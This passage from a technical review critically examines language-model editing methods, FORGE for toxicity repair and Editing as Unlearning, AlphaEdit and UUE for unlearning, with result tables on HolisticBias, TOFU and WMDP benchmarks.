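FORGE-NS, the projection editor, changes the second MLP matrix in layers between about 28% and 67% of the way up the network. It takes the key from the point where the model generated "rotten" and moves the corresponding output towards the direction for "good", spreading the change over the edited layers. Like AlphaEdit, it computes the projection matrix from the keys of a neutral corpus. It also adds each repaired key to the set that later edits should preserve.

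In the example, the model generates "rotten" right after the word "a". In the BetaEdit experiments, keys taken at such common words interfered with one another over hundreds of edits. FORGE makes far fewer edits, so its tests don't show whether its keys would interfere too.

FORGE-QP edits only the output matrix, which turns the last layer's activation $h$ into a logit for every token. Each token has its own row in this matrix. If $w'_{\text{good}}$ and $w'_{\text{rotten}}$ are the rows after the edit, the editor requires

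$$(w'_{\text{good}} - w'_{\text{rotten}})\cdot h \ge 0.1$$

Before the edit the difference is $5.5 - 6.0 = -0.5$, so the edit has to raise it by at least 0.6. For "lousy" it has to raise the difference by at least 0.4.

Similar inequalities protect words that the model should keep choosing. They cover positions already repaired in the same text, positions in texts repaired earlier, and 50 neutral prompts on subjects such as weather and geography. The editor then solves a quadratic program to find the smallest change that satisfies all the inequalities. To keep the problem manageable, it limits the change to the form $UA$, where the four columns of $U$ are the main output directions of the matrix and the solver chooses $A$.

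*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method to repair text classifiers. The edited layer was followed by a nonlinear function, so the inequalities were approximate and the solver had to correct them over several rounds. In FORGE, nothing nonlinear comes between the output matrix and the logits, so the inequalities are exact. The solver found a solution for every repair in the experiments.

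The only guarantee the two editors share is that no accepted edit raises the toxicity score of the text under repair by more than 0.02. This guarantee is weak because it doesn't require the score to fall, and over 15 repairs it would allow a total rise of 0.3. FORGE-QP also guarantees the margins at every position it repairs or protects, while FORGE-NS guarantees no margin for any particular word. FORGE-NS protects ordinary text only as far as the neutral corpus represents it, and Hsu and colleagues don't say which corpus they used or where they set the threshold for the null space.

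Even the exact guarantee holds for only one value of $h$, and a different prompt produces a different $h$. A margin of 0.1 makes "good" only $e^{0.1} \approx 1.1$ times as probable as "rotten". That is enough under greedy decoding, but a model that samples words according to their probabilities could still write "rotten" almost as often as "good". Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees apply only to texts used in the repair, not to new prompts with the same defect.

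### Results on five models

The prompts come from HolisticBias, a dataset that Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) introduced in *I'm sorry to hear that*. It puts nearly 600 terms for groups of people into 26 sentence templates, such as "What do you think about ...?". FORGE uses the gender and sex terms, such as "trans" and "agender". Hsu and colleagues repaired each model with a few dozen prompts and tested it on 1,886 others. They measured perplexity on 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

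They compared FORGE with full fine-tuning and with LoRA applied to the output matrix. Both baselines used the same repair prompts and learned to make the model's toxic continuations less probable, with an ordinary training loss on clean prompts to preserve general ability. Each cell below gives the change in average toxicity, then the change in perplexity, both in per cent:

| Model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | FORGE-NS | FORGE-QP |
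|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −67.8 / +26.5 | −79.9 / +407 | −91.4 / +3.1 | −70.9 / +7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −46.7 / +108 | −69.7 / +8,188 | −71.6 / +0.4 | −75.5 / +6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −58.5 / +20.6 | −63.7 / +3,110 | −70.5 / +0.1 | −90.1 / +6.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −32.4 / +69.4 | −96.9 / +7,438 | −88.0 / +20.0 | −87.3 / +20.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −18.8 / +188 | −91.9 / +29,620 | −93.7 / +10.5 | −75.9 / +11.9 |

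FORGE-NS reduced toxicity by 70.5–93.7% while perplexity rose by 0.1–20%. Full fine-tuning reduced toxicity by similar amounts but ruined the models. Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity rose from about 14 to more than 4,000, so its low toxicity score is probably another case of incoherent text being scored as non-toxic.

FORGE-NS raised perplexity less than FORGE-QP did on every model, even though it made a larger relative change to the matrices it edited (6.7–10.1%, against 2.1–9.2%). An effective projection would produce this pattern, but the two editors change different matrices, and Hsu and colleagues didn't test FORGE-NS without the projection, so it is unclear how much the projection contributed. The 20% rise in perplexity on Llama-3.2-1B shows that ordinary text was far from fully protected.

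The paper's other main measure is a bias score. If $T_g$ is the average toxicity of continuations for group $g$ and $\bar{T}$ the average over all groups, the score is

$$B = \sum_g \lvert \bar{T} - T_g \rvert$$

FORGE-NS lowered the bias score $B$ by 77.5–99.5%. This is mostly not separate evidence of fairness, because halving the toxicity for every group would also halve $B$. Still, toxicity and bias can move in opposite directions. On Llama-3.2-1B, LoRA reduced toxicity by 32.4% but raised $B$ by 7.3%, so the groups became less equal.

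On GPT-2, Hsu and colleagues also tried Attention Pruning, which removes the attention heads that contribute most to bias. It reduced toxicity by 66.0% and raised perplexity by 19.2%. Both results are worse than those of either FORGE editor.

### How strong the fine-tuning baselines are

Full fine-tuning raised perplexity so much partly because training continued until the bias measure stopped improving, with no check on perplexity. Hsu and colleagues reran it on GPT-2 with a rule that stopped training once perplexity had risen by more than a set amount. With the strictest limit, 20%, training stopped after one epoch (one pass through the data), when perplexity was up 22.9% instead of 407% and the bias score was down 82.6%. That reduced bias more than FORGE-QP did (72.3%), but raised perplexity about three times as much. FORGE-NS still did better on both measures, with a 94.1% reduction in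 bias and a 3.1% rise in perplexity. The researchers didn't repeat this test on the Llama and Qwen models, where the collapse was worst.

Training every weight on a few dozen prompts is also a weak baseline. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuning for editing facts and dropped full-parameter training because it damaged general ability. They succeeded by training one well-chosen part of the network, usually a single MLP matrix, on mixed batches of examples. In Llama 3 8B, switching from one example at a time to repeated passes through the whole set raised one method's success rate from 75–80% to almost 100%. FORGE's baselines already use batches, but none trains a single MLP matrix.

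With plenty of data, edits from fine-tuning can also do little damage to the model. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) subtracted a toxic task vector from GPT-2 Large, which cut the share of toxic texts from 4.8% to 0.8% and kept perplexity within 0.5 points of its original value.

The most useful comparison would use fine-tuning as the editor inside FORGE. Any editor can replace FORGE-NS or FORGE-QP, so a few gradient steps on one matrix could train the model to produce "good" instead of "rotten", and the edit could go through the same check. In the current comparison, FORGE's editors have a specific word to change and a replacement for it, while the baselines are only trained to avoid whole continuations. The table therefore shows that the complete system beats these forms of fine-tuning on very little data, but not that projection or constraint solving makes better edits than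 gradient steps.

### Repairing from a handful of examples

A developer who has just discovered a problem may have only a few examples of it. To test this situation, Hsu and colleagues varied the number of repair prompts for GPT-2 from 1 to 42 and measured bias on the full test set each time. With FORGE-QP, bias fell in steps and never rose as they added prompts. FORGE-NS did poorly with very few prompts, then settled at a low level of bias. LoRA's results fluctuated all the way to 42 prompts. Full fine-tuning lowered bias faster but was also erratic.

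Part of FORGE's stability follows from its design. In the full GPT-2 run with FORGE-QP, only 9 of the 42 prompts needed a repair, and the other 33 were already below the toxicity threshold. Adding one of those 33 changes nothing, so the curve has to be flat there. (This count doesn't match the appendix, where 36–40 prompts per model took part in repair.) FORGE-QP made 17 attempts on the nine prompts and kept 16 of the edits.

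Still, 16 edits lowered average toxicity by 70.9% on 1,886 new prompts. This may be because the model's toxic replies to these prompts depend on a few words, so suppressing those words in a few contexts affects many others. The test prompts also come from the same dataset as the repair prompts and use the same kinds of descriptors and templates, so FORGE may not generalise as well to insults in other kinds of text.

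### Why the better editor differs between Llama and Qwen

FORGE-NS worked better on GPT-2 and the two Llama models, while FORGE-QP worked better on the two Qwen models. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on where in the network each model selects a toxic word. To find this point, they zeroed the MLP output of one layer at a time, generated text again, and measured how much toxicity fell.

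In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was strongest 67% of the way through the layers, at the upper end of the range that FORGE-NS edits. In Qwen2.5-3B, it was strongest at 91–97%, above that range and close to the output matrix that FORGE-QP edits. This fits the explanation, but the researchers reported the probe for only these two models and excluded a first-layer signal they considered spurious.

The difference between the editors is also small on two of the four models. On Llama-3.2-1B, they reduced toxicity by almost the same amount (88.0% and 87.3%), although FORGE-NS reduced bias more. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, FORGE-QP led by only four points on toxicity and less than two on bias.

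Earlier work gives reason to doubt that such a probe can choose the best place to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) measured how well causal tracing, the method behind ROME, predicts where edits to facts succeed. After accounting for the choice of layer, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in success. The best layer may also depend on both the task and the model. For facts, Yang, Tang and colleagues got their best results from layer 6 in Qwen2.5-7B, near the bottom of the network, and from layer 22 in Llama 3 8B.

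The GPT-2 results don't fully fit either. In *GloSS over Toxicity*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) found the most toxic directions of GPT-2 Medium mainly in layers 14, 15, 18, 20 and 21 of 24. Three of those five layers are above the range that FORGE-NS edits, yet FORGE-NS clearly beat FORGE-QP on GPT-2. A more direct test would be to apply FORGE-NS to the upper layers of Qwen2.5-3B and see whether it catches up with FORGE-QP.

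### One classifier, one kind of prompt, one measure of ability

FORGE uses Detoxify to find the word to repair, sort the replacements, decide whether to keep each edit and grade the final result. If an edit replaces an obvious insult with one that Detoxify misses, FORGE counts it as a success. Detoxify is also likely to label a comment containing swear words as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent, according to Hanu's documentation page for the classifier, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*. FORGE's low threshold of 0.1 probably adds to these false alarms. *UniDetox* (2025), which uses the same family of classifiers, counts a text as toxic only if it scores above 0.5.

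A second classifier could give quite different results. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared four classifiers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. On RealToxicityPrompts, one pair scored 0.331 and another 0.006.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, took more care over this problem by using one classifier to filter a model's output and another to grade it, and by asking people to rate the texts. The raters confirmed that toxicity had fallen. But after strong detoxification, most of the texts that the grading classifier still rated as very toxic were harmless according to the raters. For one model, 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Models trained on filtered text also became worse at predicting text about women and ethnic minorities.

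These findings matter for FORGE because all its prompts mention gender or sex. An edited model could get a low toxicity score by saying less about trans people, or only bland things about them, and neither that score nor perplexity on Wikipedia text would reveal it. Hsu and colleagues report no human ratings. Dong and colleagues did have two annotators label the responses of one model edited with DINM, and their safety classifier agreed with the annotators at least 95% of the time.

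The experiments also leave out race, religion and the other groups in HolisticBias. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one kind of bias can make others worse, so an improvement on gender can't replace tests on the other groups.

Perplexity is the only measure of general ability in the FORGE experiments, and it can miss lost knowledge. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that the model with lower perplexity isn't always more accurate. Perplexity can also overstate the loss. In one case in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), unlearning made a model less fluent without changing how it ranked any of the correct answers.

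Perplexity is still informative. *PreUnlearn* (2026) used gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared three groups of Wikipedia passages. Accuracy on questions about the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points, and perplexity rose most in the group with the largest drop and least in the group with the smallest. The thousandfold differences between FORGE and full fine-tuning therefore reflect real damage, but it is hard to tell from a rise of 3% or 10% which abilities a model has lost.

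The tests also don't measure repetition in the continuations. A model could predict Wikipedia text normally and still answer every prompt about gender with the same harmless phrase. *UniDetox* would be more likely to detect this, because it samples 25 continuations per prompt, counts how many distinct words and phrases they contain, and tests the edited models on MMLU.

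## Editing as Unlearning and UUE: what to write in place of the knowledge

AlphaEdit needs a target output for every key it edits. FORGE could replace an insult with a harmless word, but a question about making a virus more dangerous has no obvious harmless answer. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a refusal, which the model learns as if it were a new fact. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* objects that a fixed refusal may hide the knowledge without removing it. Its method, UUE (Untargeted Unlearning via Null-space-guided Editing), pushes the model's activations away from those that lead to the answer, without prescribing replacement text.

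### A refusal as the new fact

An ordinary edit pairs a question with a corrected answer. Li and colleagues instead pair each question in the forget set with a sentence such as "I don't know" and run the editor as usual, so only the desired outputs $V_1$ change in AlphaEdit's equations. They reason that an unlearned model should treat a forgotten fact like one absent from its training data, and that chat models usually give this kind of answer to questions about such facts.

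They tried this with the editors ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, GRACE and WISE. GRACE and WISE keep their edits outside the original weights, GRACE in a table of keys and values and WISE in a second set of weights. The baselines were gradient ascent, gradient difference, a variant of gradient ascent that penalises changed predictions on the retain set, and a method labelled DPO, whose stated loss trains the model on refusals and on retained answers.

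The experiments cover two kinds of knowledge. For pretrained knowledge, the researchers used 217 questions about real authors and world facts from the TOFU benchmark and tried to make the models forget the answers to 40 of them. For fine-tuned knowledge, they used PISTOL, a set of 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts. They first trained the models on all the contracts, then tried to remove the answers to 20 questions.

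The main measure is the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. Before unlearning, this overlap was 0.82 for Llama-2-7B and 0.86 for Mistral-7B on the world facts, and 1.00 for both on the contracts. In each cell below, the first number is the overlap on forgotten questions, which should be low, and the second is the overlap on retained questions, which should be high:

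| Method | Llama-2, world facts | Mistral, world facts | Llama-2, contracts | Mistral, contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| DPO | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.06 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |

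Li and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit and WISE are strong baselines for unlearning, especially for pretrained knowledge. The Llama-2 results on world facts support this. Adding the word overlap with correct answers on retained facts to one minus the overlap on forgotten facts gives a score where 2 is ideal and 1 is useless. AlphaEdit scores 1.61 and gradient difference 1.32. On Mistral, gradient difference does better, scoring 1.52 to AlphaEdit's 1.40. On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit does better than gradient difference, DPO and WISE, but its answers to the forgotten questions still contain about half the correct words (0.52).

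On the contracts, AlphaEdit removed the targeted answers and most of the others. With twice as many contract questions (40), Llama-2's overlap on the retained contracts fell to 0.01, while its overlap on world facts was still 0.73. On Mistral, both fell to 0.02.

Li and colleagues suggest that models store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently, but the similarity of the contracts may matter more. The questions all have much the same form, so their keys are probably very similar, and AlphaEdit's sample of general text contains nothing like them. In Llama-2, three of the four fine-tuning baselines, which use no projection, showed the same pattern. They reduced the overlap on retained contracts to 0.01 or 0.02 but left much more of the world knowledge intact. Only gradient difference, which trains directly on the retained contracts, kept most of them, with an overlap of 0.80. When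 the target is hazardous knowledge, benign virology is the equivalent of the retained contracts.

The settings also put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. To save compute, the researchers used 1,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000 to estimate the space to be protected. In AlphaEdit's original tests, even cutting the sample to a tenth damaged related facts. A larger sample of general text might have protected more of the world facts, but it would hardly have covered invented contracts.

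### Rephrased questions and better refusals

To test whether the refusals depended on a question's wording, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the 40 world-fact questions and asked the edited Llama-2 again. AlphaEdit's overlap rose from 0.08 to 0.14, a smaller rise than for the other methods that had left the model usable. Overlap rose from 0.30 to 0.42 for gradient difference, from 0.36 to 0.52 for DPO and from 0.28 to 0.46 for WISE. This is good evidence that AlphaEdit's effect carries over to rephrased questions in English. The test didn't cover other ways of reaching the fact, such as a question that requires it as an intermediate step.

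A low overlap also doesn't mean that the model gave the refusal. In one example, AlphaEdit suppressed the answer but produced stray words instead. For each question, the researchers therefore had the model write a separate refusal before the edit that mentions the question's topic, such as "Sorry, I have no knowledge about the author name of Harry Potter." Twenty people rated the new refusals with AlphaEdit as more trustworthy and more relevant to the question, and overlap on rephrased questions fell from 0.21 to 0.10. They also rated the refusals with WISE as more relevant, but overlap on the original questions rose from 0.26 to 0.46.

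Using the same refusal for many questions also makes it possible to combine them into fewer edits. ROME and MEMIT normally ruin the model when they make dozens of edits. Li and colleagues joined the questions in groups of five and gave each group one refusal, so 80 questions needed only 16 edits. Overlap on retained questions rose from almost zero to 0.67 for ROME and 0.70 for MEMIT, and overlap on forgotten questions was about 0.05. Without grouping, AlphaEdit scored 0.75 on retained questions and 0.11 on forgotten ones. Making fewer edits therefore protected the model about as well as AlphaEdit's projection did, at least for 80 short questions.

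### Later tests of AlphaEdit as an unlearner

Two studies from 2026 use AlphaEdit as a baseline and find it much less effective on some kinds of question. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, measured the average probability that the model still gives to the original answer. After the removal of 1,000 facts from Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Test | Unedited (%) | AlphaEdit (%) | ZeroUnlearn-GD (%) |
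|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact statements | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| CounterFact paraphrases | 22.5 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| ZsRE questions | 40.7 | 33.5 | 31.4 |
| MQuAKE questions | 64.9 | 29.7 | 27.5 |

AlphaEdit almost eliminated the original answers in CounterFact, whose prompts are unfinished statements, but barely reduced them in the question-answering set ZsRE. On CounterFact, it also lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts from 23.4% to 15.5%. On RWKU, a benchmark about real people and other real-world entities, it lowered the score of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B by only two to four points from about 39%. The comparison did not include a model that had never learned these facts, so it is unclear how low the scores on ZsRE and RWKU could go.

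ZeroUnlearn itself applies a null-space constraint on the output side. Suppose the columns of $M_f$ are the outputs that the MLP block originally gave for the forgotten facts. The method multiplies the second MLP matrix by a matrix $D$ that satisfies

$$W' = DW, \qquad M_f^{\top}D = 0$$

Every new output is then perpendicular to every old output in $M_f$. Within that constraint, the method moves the forgotten facts towards a neutral target and changes other outputs as little as possible. Lin and colleagues say this avoids the trade-off between forgetting and general ability. But as with ProFS, ordinary text also loses any part of its output that lies in the deleted directions. On CounterFact, accuracy on neighbouring facts was 20.6% after removing 10 facts and 12.2% after removing 1,000, and perplexity rose from 13.1 to 14.3. For large batches, the researchers therefore use ZeroUnlearn-GD,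 which returns to AlphaEdit's projection of the keys and adds a penalty on outputs that resemble the old ones.

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tests more ways of asking about a fact than paraphrasing. The benchmark takes facts from Wikidata, a public database, and asks about each one directly, in paraphrase, in reverse, and through chains of two or three facts. If the fact is that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, a chained question might ask which physicist who developed relativity won it. The facts the model should keep are about the same subject but unrelated to the fact being removed, such as Einstein's birthplace.

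The forgetting scores below are 100% minus the overlap with the correct answer, so higher is better. The last column is the overlap on the retained facts. The model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Direct (%) | Paraphrased (%) | Reversed (%) | Chained (%) | Retained facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 72.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.7 | 46.2 | 28.9 | 34.8 | 51.4 |
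| WISE | 32.4 | 37.1 | 44.5 | 22.9 | 59.1 |
| NPO | 63.5 | 59.5 | 20.9 | 40.6 | 93.8 |

AlphaEdit removed less than half of what it should have and lowered the score on retained facts by 21 points. NPO, the fine-tuning method with the bounded forgetting loss, preserved the retained facts and removed more than AlphaEdit on every test except reversed questions. On Mistral-7B, AlphaEdit's forgetting rate on direct questions was 83.1%, but the score on retained facts fell from 65.3% to 36.9%.

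The choice of retained facts probably explains part of this loss. AlphaEdit takes its key at the last token of the subject's name, so two sentences that begin with "Einstein" produce the same key there, whatever follows. An edit there can easily affect all of the model's knowledge of Einstein. The comparison also favours NPO somewhat, because Dahal and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each fine-tuning method but ran the editors with settings from earlier work.

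### Does a refusal only hide the answer?

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* objects to refusal targets for two reasons. Forcing very different questions towards one response may distort the model more than necessary, and the model may learn to refuse while retaining the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, similarly classes model editing as suppression of behaviour for the facts it targets.

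The tests of refusal editing can't rule this out, because they mostly count words in the model's answers. Li and colleagues also report a measure intended to show the probability of the correct answer, but it is hard to trust because it was highest, at 0.82, for a MEMIT model that could no longer answer anything.

A model can stop giving an answer but still assign its words a high probability. GONE introduces a fine-tuning method that combines NPO with training on neighbouring facts. On Llama-3, this method got a forgetting score of 100% on direct questions, but the average probability the model gave to the words of the forgotten answers fell only from 0.94 to 0.79. The method doesn't use refusals, so the problem isn't specific to them.

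There is little evidence that a different target text would help. Lin and colleagues tested three targets for ZeroUnlearn on CounterFact. The original answers kept an average probability of 0.4% with the end-of-text marker, 1.0% with "I don't know." and 0.2% with "Hello." On ZsRE, all three targets left it at 27–28%. The greeting worked about as well as the refusal, which suggests that the target's meaning hardly matters for this method. Removing the target and keeping only the constraint that new outputs be perpendicular to old ones raised the probability on ZsRE by 0.3 to 3.4 percentage points in three models, which is no more than the variation between random samples.

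*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared three kinds of target, including an evasive answer and an incorrect one, and found that the best choice depended on the editor. With most combinations of target and editor, the edited model forgot too little to match a comparison model that was never trained on the data.

### How UUE derives its update

UUE leaves the model's original weights unchanged. In several middle layers, it inserts a square matrix $U$, called an adapter, directly after the MLP block. The adapter replaces the block's output $h$ with $Uh$. $U$ starts as the identity matrix $I$, so the model initially behaves as before. The edit then adds a change $E$ to $U$. Because the edit applies to $U$, the keys are the MLP block's outputs. UUE collects these outputs for every token of the forget set as the columns of $H_F$ and for the retain set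 as the columns of $H_R$.

The first step is to find out which way the original answer lies. For each token, UUE searches by gradient descent for a vector $\delta$ that makes the original answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ more probable when added to $h$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\,\big[-\log p(y\mid x;\ h+\delta)\big], \qquad a = h + \delta^*$$

The vector $a$ is thus an output that would make the model more confident in the knowledge to be removed. UUE moves the adapter's output toward the opposite vector, $-a$. The distance to $-a$ has a minimum, so the problem has a solution. Maximizing the distance from $a$ would have the same fault as gradient ascent, because that distance has no upper limit.

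UUE computes its projection matrix $N$ just as AlphaEdit computes $P$, from the eigenvectors of $H_RH_R^{\top}$ whose eigenvalues lie below a threshold $\gamma$. It then allows only changes that satisfy $E = EN$. With the vectors $a$ as the columns of $A_F$, the objective is to minimise

$$\lVert (I+E)H_F + A_F\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert E\rVert^2$$

The first term is the distance from the opposite points, and the second limits the size of the change. Setting the derivative to zero within the permitted directions gives

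$$\big((I+E)H_F + A_F\big)H_F^{\top}N + \lambda E = 0$$

and solving for $E$ gives the update:

$$E = -(H_F + A_F)\,H_F^{\top}N\left(H_FH_F^{\top}N + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

This is AlphaEdit's formula with $R = -(H_F + A_F)$ as the desired change and without the term for earlier edits. It uses a new target but keeps the algebra that protects ordinary text.

With a single forget token, the result is easy to read. The adapter's new output is

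$$h - s\,(h+a), \qquad s = \frac{\lVert Nh\rVert^2}{\lambda + \lVert Nh\rVert^2}$$

where $s$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much of $h$ falls in directions that the retain set hardly uses. For example, take $h = (2, 1)$ and $\delta^* = (0, 1)$, so that $a = (2, 2)$:

| Share of the change achieved, $s$ | Output after the edit |
|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) |
| 0.1 | (1.6, 0.7) |
| 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |
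| 1 | (−2, −2) |

An edit that makes a tenth of the intended change only weakens the original signal. An edit that makes half the change nearly cancels the block's output, and only a complete edit reverses that output.

### The bound and the case where no edit is possible

As with AlphaEdit, the protection of retained outputs is only approximate:

$$\lVert EH_R\rVert \le \sqrt{\gamma}\,\lVert E\rVert$$

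With UUE's default threshold of 0.01, the total change in the retained outputs is therefore at most a tenth of the size of the update. This is AlphaEdit's bound without the squares. Because the bound grows with the size of the update, an edit that needs a large $E$ can still disturb ordinary text.

The same projection limits what the edit can remove. Since $E = EN$, the change to the forget set's outputs is

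$$EH_F = ENH_F$$

If $NH_F = 0$, the forget set uses no direction that the retain set leaves free, so the change is zero for every permitted $E$ and no edit of this kind can remove anything. In the formula for a single token, this is the case $s = 0$. Hazardous text probably lies between this extreme and complete separation, so choosing a new target can't solve the problem of overlap with benign science.

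Reversing an activation from $a$ to $-a$ also destroys no information, because the sign change can be undone. It only changes how the later layers respond. UUE's objection to refusals therefore applies to its own target, $-a$, as well. The adapter is also detachable, so the original weights stay intact underneath it.

A second version, UUE-L, restricts the update to a product of two narrow matrices, as LoRA does, and trains them by gradient descent with the same projection and targets. In a model with 4,096-entry activations, this reduces the number of values to train in each layer from about 16.8 million to 262,000. It saves only a modest amount of time, because solving the final equation took just 5.5% of UUE's running time in a test on the 1.3-billion-parameter model Phi-1.5. Most of the time went into the eigendecomposition and the search for $a$. UUE was faster than all the baselines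 in the same test.

### Partial forgetting on WMDP

For hazardous knowledge, the researchers edited layers 12 to 18 of Zephyr-7B. An ideal method would bring both WMDP scores to 25% and leave MMLU unchanged:

| Method | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64.5 | 44.5 | 60.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| NPO | 48.2 | 34.1 | 44.0 |
| RMU | 40.9 | 30.4 | 42.4 |
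| UUE | 37.0 | 33.8 | 48.7 |
| UUE-L | 35.8 | 33.1 | 49.3 |

UUE removed only part of the hazardous knowledge, and it also weakened the model's general knowledge. The model lost about 70% of its advantage over random guessing (25%) in biology and 55% in cybersecurity. On MMLU, it lost about a third of its advantage, a drop of 12 points. The edited model still does noticeably better than chance on hazardous biology questions.

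UUE still balances forgetting and general ability better than the other methods in the table. Gradient ascent reduced WMDP accuracy to chance only by destroying the model. RMU had almost the same average as UUE on the two WMDP tests but scored six points lower on MMLU, though its results vary a good deal between papers. The evaluation also concentrates on MMLU subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, so UUE may have damaged distant subjects less than the 12-point drop suggests, but the scores aren't broken down by subject.

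The loss of general ability varied between models. In Phi-1.5, UUE lowered the biology score from 53.3% to 40.5% and the cybersecurity score from 33.4% to 28.3%, while MMLU fell by only about two points. In the much larger Yi-34B-Chat, biology fell from 75.3% to 45.2%, cybersecurity from 49.7% to 27.4% and MMLU from 72.6% to 71.0%. Yi lost much less general ability than Zephyr, but it also retained far more of its biology knowledge.

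The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct appear to contain an error. The published scores for the unedited model are 47.2% in biology and 70.8% in cybersecurity, but the other three models all score higher in biology than in cybersecurity, by about 20 points or more. If the published scores were right, RMU would also have lowered cybersecurity by 42 points while leaving biology almost unchanged, at 46.9%. The two original scores are probably swapped. If they are, UUE reduced biology from 70.8% to 31.6% and cybersecurity from 47.2% to 22.9%, while MMLU fell from 63.1% to 59.0%. This would be UUE's best result for hazardous knowledge.

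### Invented authors are easier to forget

UUE did less damage on TOFU, where the task was to forget 1% of the invented authors. In Llama-2-7B, overlap with the forgotten answers fell from 0.95 to 0.46. Overlap on the retained authors fell from 0.98 to 0.91, and model utility fell from 0.627 to 0.614. The retain set included questions about the remaining authors as well as Wikitext, so the projection could directly protect the knowledge closest to the forget set. The retain set for WMDP contained only Wikitext. Adding benign academic papers, as the method's general description recommends for WMDP, might have reduced the loss on MMLU but would also have left fewer directions for the edit.

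The comparison model that never saw the forgotten authors had an overlap of 0.40 with the correct answers, because it guessed in the same style instead of refusing. This counts against the argument that a model without the knowledge would naturally refuse. In Phi-1.5, UUE had an overlap of 0.32, below the comparison model's 0.44. An unusually low overlap can reveal that someone has edited the model.

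TOFU's forget quality score is a p-value from a test that compares the unlearned model's outputs with those of a model without the knowledge. It is 1 when the outputs have the same distribution, and a value below 0.05 conventionally means that the difference is statistically significant. UUE scored 0.054 on Phi-1.5 and 0.027 on Llama-2, higher than every baseline. When it had to remove 5% of the authors, both scores fell below one in a million. The other methods mostly scored even lower, but by this standard UUE didn't produce a model that resembled one without the knowledge.

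### Which parts of UUE matter

The researchers removed the projection by replacing $N$ with the identity matrix and left everything else unchanged. When Phi-1.5 was edited to forget 1% of TOFU's authors, model utility and overlap on the retained authors both dropped substantially. Forget quality dropped too, even though the edit was less constrained. This is good evidence that the projection helps on TOFU, though the same test on WMDP would be more informative about hazardous knowledge.

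The choice of target also matters. Keeping the projection but training to maximise the distance from $a$, instead of aiming for $-a$, left an overlap of 0.71 with the forgotten answers, compared with 0.32 for UUE. The researchers didn't try the same adapter and projection with a refusal as the target, which would best test their objection to refusals. They also didn't include AlphaEdit as a baseline.

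They also varied the threshold and the layers on the same task:

| Setting | Forget quality | Overlap, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: $\gamma = 0.01$, layers 10–15 | 0.054 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| $\gamma = 0.001$ | 0.042 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| $\gamma = 0.1$ | 0.054 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Layers 1–6 | 0.029 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
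| Layers 18–23 | 0.006 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.52 |

A hundredfold change in the threshold made little difference. As the bound predicts, a strict threshold slightly weakened forgetting, and a loose one slightly damaged the rest of the model. The choice of layers mattered much more. Edits to the first six layers spread through the rest of the network and damaged the retained answers, while edits to the last layers left the model with most of the answers it was meant to forget. ProFS worked best in the upper layers, so the best layers to edit may differ between toxicity and knowledge.

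The size of the retain set affected UUE much as it had affected AlphaEdit. As the researchers reduced the number of Wikitext samples, utility and retained answers held up at first and then declined, while forgetting hardly changed. UUE evidently doesn't need an exhaustive sample of general text for this task. But TOFU's retain set still included the questions about the remaining authors, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the sample lacks the examples most similar to the forget set.

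### What the edited model writes

UUE prescribes no replacement text, and its sample answers take several forms. Asked where the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, the edited Phi-1.5 replied, "I can't reliably the birthplace." Asked about the influence of another author, it broke off after "With his literature, Nikol Nikolae". Asked about two book titles, it made up new ones. A few other answers were fluent refusals, even though UUE never trains the model to refuse. Under NPO, by contrast, the model repeated several of the original answers almost word for word.

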